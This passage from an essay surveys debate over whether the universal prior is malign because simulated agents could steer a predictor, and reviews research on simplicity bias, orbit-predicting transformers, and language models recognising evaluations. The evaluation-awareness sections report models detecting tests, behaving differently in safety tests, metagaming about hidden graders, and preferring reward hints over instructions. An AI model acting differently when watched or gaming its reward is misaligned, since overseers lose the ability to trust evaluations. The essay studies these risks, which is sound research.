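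Xu argues that his 16 bytes are tiny compared with the predictor's observations, which he thinks would contain at least a megabyte of information by the time anyone used the prior for an important decision. However, the ordinary program that simulates our universe and finds the camera has to fit the same megabyte, so this comparison does not show which of the two programs is shorter. To find that out, we have to look at where the programs differ.

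The agents' program needs bits to specify a universe and the place where it reads the string. Christiano also counts the agents' decision to write there in bits. If a civilisation would do this with probability 1/1,000, the hypothesis loses about as much weight as it would from ten extra bits of length.

In return, the agents' program saves bits on picking out the camera. The ordinary program has to find one camera in a universe that is mostly gas, rock and empty space. Agents who want to affect decisions would ignore the gas and rock and choose among the data that somebody is using to decide something. They make this choice themselves, so the program does not have to state it. Their hypothesis therefore has more weight than the ordinary one if

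bits for their universe + bits for the place + bits for the decision < bits saved on picking out the predictor

Xu guesses that the agents could ignore all but one universe in a million, or perhaps one in a billion, because predictors in the others would not use a machine that favours them. This saves 20 to 30 bits. He supposes that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them, which saves ten more. The total saving is 30 to 40 bits, but specifying the universe and the place takes 128 bits, and specifying the decision takes another ten. On these numbers, the ordinary program is ahead by about 100 bits.

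Christiano's own guess is much more favourable to the agents. He suggests they might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, at least among programs that do anything interesting. That corresponds to 20 or 30 bits for everything on the left of the inequality. With Xu's saving, the agents would match the ordinary program or be up to 20 bits ahead. Xu's saving may also be too small, since he counts the bits needed to choose among universes and among decisions, but not those needed to locate a decision-maker within a universe. If that took another 100 bits, the agents would match the ordinary program even on his estimate of 16 bytes.

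A program might make the same saving without containing any agents. It could contain the rule "use the universal prior, but keep only the data that somebody needs for an important decision". Similarly, an atheist can keep Leibniz's rule for choosing a world and leave out the God who applies it. Christiano replies that it takes more bits to describe the universal prior inside a program than to describe the simplest universes, whose inhabitants could work out the rule. His claim is hard to check, and universes that happen to develop into suitable calculating machines might be as common among short programs as universes that develop life.

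### Designers who evolved

Dawkins objects to a designer that is very complex and has no explanation. Christiano's agents are very complex, but they have the kind of explanation Dawkins recommends, since they evolved from a simple beginning under simple laws. They add nothing to the length of the program, just as the people who made hammers added nothing to the program that simulated the Earth. Dawkins also argues that intelligent beings come too late in the history of the universe to have designed it. The agents come late in their own universe, but they could still write out the data of a predictor in another one.

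The designer regress is short for these agents, because the program specifies the laws and starting pattern that produced them. Philo asked Cleanthes why he did not stop at the material world. This hypothesis does stop at a material world, though not the one the predictor seems to observe. It gives theists little support, since the agents did not create their own universe, need not be good, and might come from several civilisations. Swinburne could still ask why all the cells in their grid obey the same rule.

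Philo's complaint about an ideal world that matches the material one item by item seems to apply here too. If the agents only copy what the camera would have recorded, they explain nothing about the recording's contents. Christiano can accept this, because he does not claim otherwise. If the agents have an advantage, it is that the copy may take fewer bits to find than the original.

### Could the agents know what to write, and where?

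The agents cannot discover which cell the program reports, or how it converts that cell's state into output, because reporting a cell has no effect on the simulated universe. For every program that outputs 1 when a certain cell is alive, another of about the same length outputs 0. Christiano replies that the agents need to succeed in only a small fraction of the programs that contain them. Of all the rules for reading a string from our universe, only a tiny fraction report what a particular camera sees, so the ordinary hypothesis is at the same disadvantage. The agents can also write in many places at once.

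Another difficulty is that the simplest rules start reporting at the first step, long before there are any agents. Xu points out that the ordinary program also has to skip to the moment when the camera starts. An arbitrary moment among 10⁶⁰ steps takes about 200 bits to state. The agents' starting moment might take fewer, since they could choose one with a short description, such as step 10⁶⁰, while people switch on cameras whenever they need them.

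The blogger nostalgebraist raises a deeper doubt in a post listed in LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*. No program can calculate the universal prior, so the agents, who live inside a program, can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who does. At best, they can simulate predictors that use some approximation to it.

Suppose the approximation runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents. The agents are then simulating a predictor that simulates them. Each copy runs far more slowly than the one around it, because it has to compute all the irrelevant galaxies too. By the time the agents see the simulated predictor read one of their cells, that moment will be in their own distant past.

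A practical approximation of the universal prior would also favour fast programs, as a speed prior does, because a program that simulates a universe would take too long to run. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, so the approximation would give it hardly any weight. Nostalgebraist concludes that the agents cannot predict the universal prior well enough to make use of their influence on it, and that they have no influence on the faster methods they can predict.

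In the discussion that followed, one reader answered that people often understand a process well enough to influence it without being able to reproduce it. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess what makes a government trust one adviser more than another without building a second government. Nostalgebraist replied that small errors can sometimes have large effects. Air behaves differently in a very thin layer next to an aeroplane's wing, and an engineer who ignored the layer because it was thin would badly miscalculate the forces on the wing. The agents' approximation may contain agents who use a rougher approximation, and so on, and nobody has worked out whether the errors in this series shrink or grow. Computable approximations to the universal prior also do not always converge, as Neth observed, so the agents' weight in the exact prior may be a poor guide to their weight in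 a usable one.

However, the agents do not need the universal prior to copy a camera's record. If our universe has computable laws and the agents have enough computing power, they could simulate the camera and write down its output. They need to know about the prior only to single out the predictors that use it. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore mainly threatens the saving on the right of the inequality, and on Xu's figures the agents need all of that saving.

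Xu describes two other ways in which the saving might shrink. A predictor could choose its machine according to some precise historical detail that would take the agents a great deal of computation to simulate, so they would not know which predictors favoured them. Alternatively, every civilisation might reason as Christiano does and distrust the universal prior. If nobody used it for important decisions, the agents would have no reason to write anything.

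### Simulation without the universal prior

David Matolcsi thinks the argument does not need the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that always predicts as honestly as it can. People in a crisis with an alien civilisation ask it two questions: how likely their president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in to the aliens' territorial demands. The Oracle reasons that such a decision happens once in the real world, but that simulators could run it millions of times with little computation, especially if they simulated only the Oracle and its observations. If there are a million simulations and one original, and the Oracle cannot tell which it is in, it has about a one in a million chance of being in the original.

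This is a designer hypothesis about everything the Oracle observes. The Oracle reaches it by counting simulations instead of the bits in a program, so it doesn't have to choose a machine or find the shortest program. But it has to believe that civilisations run many simulations and that they choose moments like this one, and it can't check either belief from its observations. If the simulators never interfere, the original and the simulations contain the same observations, and no evidence will change the odds between them.

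The odds also depend on who is estimating them. In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer on the border objects that simulators interested in the Oracle would not simulate his life in detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument for the farmer to use if he were real and not just someone mentioned to it. The farmer and the Oracle could each reason correctly from their own observations and reach different conclusions.

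The universal prior comes in when the universe is infinite, because there may then be infinitely many originals and simulations, and the Oracle can't compare their numbers. It could instead give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and to moments that take fewer bits to pick out within their universe. One simulation could then outweigh the original if it took place somewhere easy to describe. Matolcsi finds the weights for universes natural but the weights for moments very odd. A friend of his accepts both, and once remarked that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have increased our weight, since it made everything near it easier to point to.

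He thinks he is probably in a simulation himself, at least while he is writing about simulations, but he would not take a $100 bet that he will soon see a message of thanks from the simulators, because the money would be worthless if he won. He doubts that this matters in practice in the medium term. Xu also says it may be irrelevant to the real world, because the universal prior is so hard to compute. Charlie Steiner agrees in the title of a post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

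### What changed Wyeth's mind

Cole Wyeth argued against Christiano in an earlier post, but partly withdrew his objections in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had assumed that the universal prior represents sound reasoning, so that if it gives weight to our being in a simulation, we should too. He now thinks the prior leaves out our knowledge that anything making predictions about our universe is part of that universe, and so receives its data through a brain, a robot or some other thing that computes. The universal prior doesn't assume this. Under it, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A program therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a robot's camera, whereas agents who care only about decision-makers would supply much of this information without the program needing extra bits.

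Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who had replied to his earlier post. Dai supposes that the predictor's planet and its simulators belong to two universes with the same laws but different starting conditions. The shortest programs then have these lengths:

planet: laws + its universe's starting conditions + location of the planet

simulation: laws + the simulators' starting conditions + location of the simulation

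Dai argues that if each simulation is about as easy to locate as the planet, it has about the same weight. With a trillion simulations, the odds would be a trillion to one against the planet. If only one civilisation in a million ran them, the odds would still be a million to one. The result depends on the assumption, which Dai states openly, that advanced civilisations commonly run such simulations.

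Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether it takes more bits to describe the agents' laws of physics or to point to the predictor's planet. He is not sure, but he argues that pointing to the planet cannot take many more. Intelligent life eventually fills the agents' universe, so once that universe has been described, defining intelligence takes few further bits. A program could take the definition from the agents' universe and use it to find the inhabited planets in ours, without letting the agents write anything. The agents would have only a small advantage over such a program.

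He also lists requirements for the agents and their universe. The universe must have a short description, and life must evolve in it, because a definition of intelligence written into the program could be used to point to the predictor directly. Evolution probably has to happen fairly quickly, because, as Abram Demski pointed out to him, very late times may take too many bits to specify. The agents must have a great deal of computing power and care about what happens in universes they will never visit, which Wyeth suspects would be a philosophical mistake.

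Some of these hypotheses also lose weight over time. A hypothesis in which the simulators interfere has to specify when they do it, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. As those moments pass without interference, such hypotheses become less probable, though Wyeth expects this to be slow. He still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, but he no longer thinks the argument contains an obvious mistake.

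Wyeth compares this argument to an argument for God. Someone who thinks of the mind as separate from the physical world may be surprised to be a conscious being and not a rock, and may infer that another conscious being made the universe because it cares about conscious beings. Wyeth used to think that Occam's razor was enough to reject both arguments. He now thinks that a predictor using the universal prior would be similarly surprised to find itself inside a robot, and that this surprise could lead it to hypotheses we would reject because we already knew that predictors need something to run on.

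### Agents in the program and agents in the output

Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory needs extra bits and computing power to include a hidden agenda. The point about bits is correct for an agent that somebody adds to a theory, but it does not apply to Christiano's agents, because no line of the program specifies them. The program for the Game of Life has the same length whether its starting pattern leads to a civilisation or dies out after a few steps.

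Xu considers a similar objection, that a program which predicts well and then stops doing so must be longer than one which simply predicts well. He answers that the program does not specify the change of behaviour, because the agents decide on it themselves. He is right about the program's length, but the decision still affects the weight of the hypothesis. Christiano counts ten bits for a probability of 1/1,000, and these have the same effect as the ten bits of instructions in Bengio and colleagues' example. They are only one term in a sum that also includes the bits for the agents' universe and the bits saved on finding the predictor.

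The point about computing power is more damaging. Simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps, and a penalty for running time would count them. The speed prior adds one bit for each doubling of running time, so 10⁶⁰ steps add about 200 bits, several times Xu's estimate of the saving. The ordinary program would receive a similar penalty if it also simulated a universe from the beginning, so both would probably receive less weight than programs that predict the camera's record by rough shortcuts. A learner with limited computing power would be unlikely to run either simulation.

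The learner could still think about simulators without running any simulations. Matolcsi's Oracle simulates nothing, and people wonder whether they are in a simulation without ever having simulated a universe. If the learner does think about simulators, they are part of its theory, and Bengio and colleagues are right to count the bits needed to describe them. That number need not be large. A learner that already knows about people and computers could add "someone is simulating this" in about as few bits as the learner that knew about people needed to add its trainer, which was 40. It should keep the addition only if it improves the predictions, and adding simulators who never interfere would not improve them.

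Bengio and colleagues expect their proposed Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because it would come closer to the one correct solution of its training problem. This holds only if that solution gives little weight to theories containing agents of the kind Christiano describes. If the system's theories included every short program, with no penalty for running time, more computing power would bring the weight it gives those theories closer to their weight in the correct solution, even if that weight is large.

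Nobody knows what that weight is. To calculate it, we would need the shortest program whose universe contains intelligent life, and there is no general way to confirm that a program is the shortest. We would also need to know how many bits it takes to find a decision-maker in our own universe, which depends on unfinished physics, and how often civilisations try to write other people's data. Our only evidence about how often they try comes from our own civilisation, which has so far only discussed the idea.

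## What trained neural networks infer about their training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, rather than searching through every short program. Large networks have more weights than they need to fit their examples, so many settings of the weights fit equally well but give different answers to new questions. Whether a network arrives at a trainer hypothesis depends on which of these settings training tends to find.

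### A preference for simple answers

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that answered yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible tables of answers. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which table it produced each time. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so they estimated each table's complexity with a method from file compression.

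A given simple table came up far more often than a given complicated one. When the random weights were fairly small, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a table's probability, much as in the universal prior. But the number of tables roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel. These networks were therefore about as likely to produce a simple table as a complicated one, whereas picking tables at random would almost always give a complicated one.

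Larger random weights weakened the preference for simple tables. Even then, the simplest tables were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average table, but this was not enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex tables. For example, if every two extra bits halve a table's probability, a table with 20 more bits is a thousand times less probable. But there are a million times more tables of that length, so the network is a thousand times more likely to produce one of them than one of the simpler tables.

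Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ tables fit the training answers perfectly, and choosing among them at random gives test results no better than guessing. When the true table was simple, the network with the stronger preference did much better than the other. It also tended to learn a table simpler than the true one. When the true table was very complicated, both networks did badly.

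Results were similar for standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, although these cases are too large for the same calculations. Mingard and colleagues also expect that training gives systems such as GPT-4 further preferences that would not show up in random networks.

These experiments measure the simplicity of a network's answers. A network that modelled a trainer and one that used a direct rule would get the same score if they gave the same answers. File compression also misses some short descriptions, such as a program that computes the digits of pi. Similarly, a trainer with a simple purpose might choose tasks with no repeating pattern, and a preference for visibly regular answers would not help a network find that purpose.

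### The universal prior and the learning coefficient

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects the universal prior with a different measure of simplicity. In many models, including neural networks, different weights can give exactly the same predictions, so the number of weights exaggerates the model's complexity. Singular learning theory, which builds on Sumio Watanabe's theorems, replaces that number with the learning coefficient, λ. If every weight makes its own difference to the predictions, λ is half the number of weights, but otherwise it can be much smaller.

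For n items of data, Troiani and Murfet prove that

−log₂ M(data) ≤ bits for the data under the best weights + λ log₂ n + smaller terms

As in two-part coding, the first term on the right is the number of bits needed to encode the data, and the second is the number needed to specify the weights. With a million data items, log₂ n is about 20. A model with 1,000 weights that all have independent effects has λ = 500, so specifying its weights takes about 10,000 bits. A model of the same size with λ = 50 needs only about 1,000.

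The proof uses a program that picks a model's weights at random and outputs data from the model, specifying the weights more precisely as it goes on. The program gives any data a probability within a factor of about five of the result of an exact Bayesian calculation for the model. Because the universal prior includes this program, the prior must give the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability the program gives it.

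The result sets only an upper limit, since some unrelated program might describe the data in far fewer bits. It also concerns a Bayesian learner that averages over all possible weights, whereas ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. The version with λ assumes that each item is an independent draw from the same source. A series of puzzles that get steadily harder violates this assumption, unless we treat the whole series as a single item and collect many such series.

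Christiano thinks fitting a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior. He expects networks to need more data than they should and to generalise in ways we would not endorse. With limited data, a system that reasons well could do better than this prior, for instance by considering only hypotheses on which it would exist. Training might therefore find a network that contains such a reasoner, and the reasoner might have aims of its own. Christiano would prefer to solve this by giving the network a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do better, though he is unsure how serious the problem is in practice.

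Mingard and colleagues' results support the modest part of this view, because changing the random weights changed the prior and greatly affected what networks learned from 64 examples. The results do not help us judge the part about inner reasoners, since a network does not need an inner reasoner to fill in 128 answers.

### Orbits without gravity

A trainer is a cause behind the data, and a network can often predict data without finding their cause. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit decades before Newton explained that shape by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained on orbits would find the gravity behind them, as Newton did.

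They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 109 million weights to predict each next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics by looking at how it generalised from a little new information. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the system's state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of this state, trained a copy of the network a little further on each one, and recorded its outputs for new orbits. A network that relied on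 the state should give similar outputs for similar states. This one often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict gravitational forces. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the network's predictions for five sets of simulated solar systems. The program found a different formula for each set, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

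The test with formulas may have been partly unfair, because Newton's formula requires the planets' masses, and their positions reveal almost nothing about those masses. Light and heavy planets follow the same orbits around a sun that barely moves. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass did not matter, and the network still did badly. They also repeated the main experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose motions reveal their masses, and got nearly identical results.

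The board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on the game's moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had tracked enough of the board to propose legal moves, which was all its training required.

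### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label. The network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring intervals, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that, inside the trained network, the representations of labels for points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds.

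New networks were trained on ordinary numerical coordinates, with a little random error added so that they learned to recover from their own mistakes. When a network could see 100 earlier positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the gravitational force only approximately. When it could see only two, the reverse was true. Two positions give a body's location and velocity, which is all Newton's law needs, but they are too few to show the shape of an orbit.

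The networks with longer histories also made better predictions. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out small errors, whereas calculating each step from the last two positions lets them build up. Liu and colleagues call networks that use the step-by-step method Newtonian and regard them as closer to real scientific understanding, but they had to withhold useful earlier positions to produce them.

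Their method also differs from Vafa and colleagues'. Reading a quantity from a network's activity does not show that the network would use it in a new task, which is partly why Vafa and colleagues designed their test. The two-position networks might not pass that test.

Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated orbit was an exact ellipse, and knowing about forces could not have improved the predictions. This explains why a network with enough history would stop at ellipses. If the planets had disturbed each other, as Neptune disturbs Uranus, ellipses would have left errors that only forces could explain.

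A trainer who affects the data only through a regular pattern is like gravity in these simulations. As with the direct model, adding the trainer would not improve the network's predictions, so we should expect the network to learn the pattern without representing the trainer.

But a network might also fail to infer that it has a trainer when doing so would help. The network in the orbit experiment did not learn one law that applied everywhere, though such a law would have been shorter than the collection of formulas its answers suggested. Similarly, a network might learn nine separate rules about its tasks even though a single purpose would explain them all. The orbit experiment makes this plausible but is weak evidence for it, because knowing the forces did not help the network until Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks.

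### Language models that recognise tests

Language models are trained on text about examinations, AI companies and the tests those companies run on their models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) dates the first sign that models could recognise such tests to 2024. In a test of its ability to find a particular sentence in a long text, Claude 3 Opus suggested that somebody had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

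Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues report the results of the first systematic measurement, which Needham and colleagues made in 2025. Needham's team showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

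Li and colleagues ran a newer version with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model they tested scored higher than the company's older ones. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

A model can do well at this without any idea of who tests it or why. Some questions are about phrasing and tone, which anyone who had read enough transcripts could judge. Style can also mislead the models. Every model Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like ordinary use than conversations written by other models. The writer's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings of ordinary conversations.

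The answers also depend on the question. On two collections of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to test a model, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. It may have recognised the collections while finding the tasks realistic. We can't tell from either answer whether it had a general hypothesis about the people who set the tasks.

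Asking a model about tests may prompt it to consider whether it is being tested, so researchers also look for cases where a model raises the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some of its runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5.

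Such remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is about such cases. Li and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour in safety tests by altering the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. So recognising a test can affect what a model does, whether or not the model mentions it.

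### Reasoning about rewards

A trainer hypothesis includes recognising a test, but it also concerns why the learner receives its tasks and rewards. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the model's scenario. A model that reasons about which answer a hidden grader would accept is metagaming, even if it does not consider whether the exercise is a safety test.

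Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Their organisations had reported in September 2025 on an experimental stage in the training of OpenAI's model o3, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to improve the model's abilities. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning about Reward*, metagaming increased during this stage, before OpenAI had given the model any safety training.

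This timing matters because safety training might just teach a model to talk about tests, but here the increase came while the model was practising ordinary tasks for reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* adds that, during such training, the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions when the two conflicted.

The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether metagaming occurs in the published examples. One example is the model's answer to a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about models' own circumstances. Such a question prompts the model to think about its circumstances, so the answer is poor evidence that it does so unprompted. The increase during training is better evidence, provided researchers classified the early and late transcripts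 the same way.

### What came from text and what came from tasks

A language model could learn to recognise tests from text about AI, or it could infer a tester from the tasks themselves. Some evidence points to text or memory. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes models that claimed to remember tasks they had seen before. When choosing between honesty and misreporting, a model might remark that "this is a Redwood task", apparently meaning Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A model could not infer that name from the structure of a task, but Hobbhahn does not know how the models came to say this.

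The increase during o3's training suggests the opposite, because the tasks and rewards changed the model while the text it had read stayed the same. But the tasks may only have taught the model to use what it had read. If thinking about graders led to more reward, training would encourage it, even if the idea of a grader came entirely from text. The preference for hints about reward is also ambiguous, since a model could have learned a direct rule to follow the hint without forming any view about who gives the reward.

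To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two similar language models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with everything about AI removed, and then give both the same tasks and rewards. If only the first model began to reason about its graders, the idea probably came from text about AI. If both did, the tasks must have played a larger part, although the second model's training text would still include teachers, examiners and employers. Removing those too would cut so much text about human life that the two models might no longer be comparable.

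### A test with no text

A system trained only on games, proteins or physics has no such text to learn from. The orbit and Othello experiments tested such systems for representations of forces and boards, but not of a trainer.

The orbit data contained traces of the people who made them. Observations were a week apart in half of the solar systems and six months apart in the other half, and nothing about the planets' motion explains the choice of a week. But two numbers are enough to record the intervals, so the network did not have to represent anyone who chose them. The researchers also sampled the solar systems at random, so the order of the systems gave no further clue.

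The network could not have had access to the order of its training examples anyway. Each example changes the weights, but the network predicts only what comes next within that example, and it keeps no record of earlier ones that would show them getting harder. The learner in the invented case kept such a record, and a network would need one too before it could compare hypotheses about the order of its tasks.

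A suitable experiment would therefore include the record in the network's input. The network would solve wordless puzzles made of shapes, and with each one it would see its previous puzzles, answers and rewards. It would also have to predict the next puzzle. In each session, a separate program would choose the puzzles to serve one of many purposes. For example, the program might try to get the network to master every type of puzzle, to find the type the network does worst, or to keep the network failing.

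A second network would receive the same puzzles in the same order. The program chose them in response to the first network's answers, so they would not depend on the second network's answers. A difference between the two networks could then show what the first had learned from being taught, rather than from the puzzles alone.

The researchers could then adapt Vafa and colleagues' test. They would train each network further on a few examples in which the right answer depended only on the program's purpose, and see how it generalised. A network that represented purposes should treat two sessions with the same purpose alike, even if their puzzles looked different. The researchers could also introduce a new weakness, perhaps by rotating the shapes. A program that aimed at mastery would respond with practice on rotated shapes, but a list of rules about the old weaknesses would not predict this.

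Before drawing conclusions from a failure, the researchers would have to check that information about the purpose helped to predict the puzzles. They could compare a predictor given the purpose with the best one they could build from direct rules. If the two did equally well, training would not have favored inferring a purpose, just as training on exact ellipses did not favor inferring forces. If the information helped and the network still failed, longer training might change the result, since a hypothesis that improves each prediction only slightly needs many puzzles to make up for its added complexity. A success would be easier to interpret, because a network trained without any text could have learned about the purpose only from its tasks and rewards.
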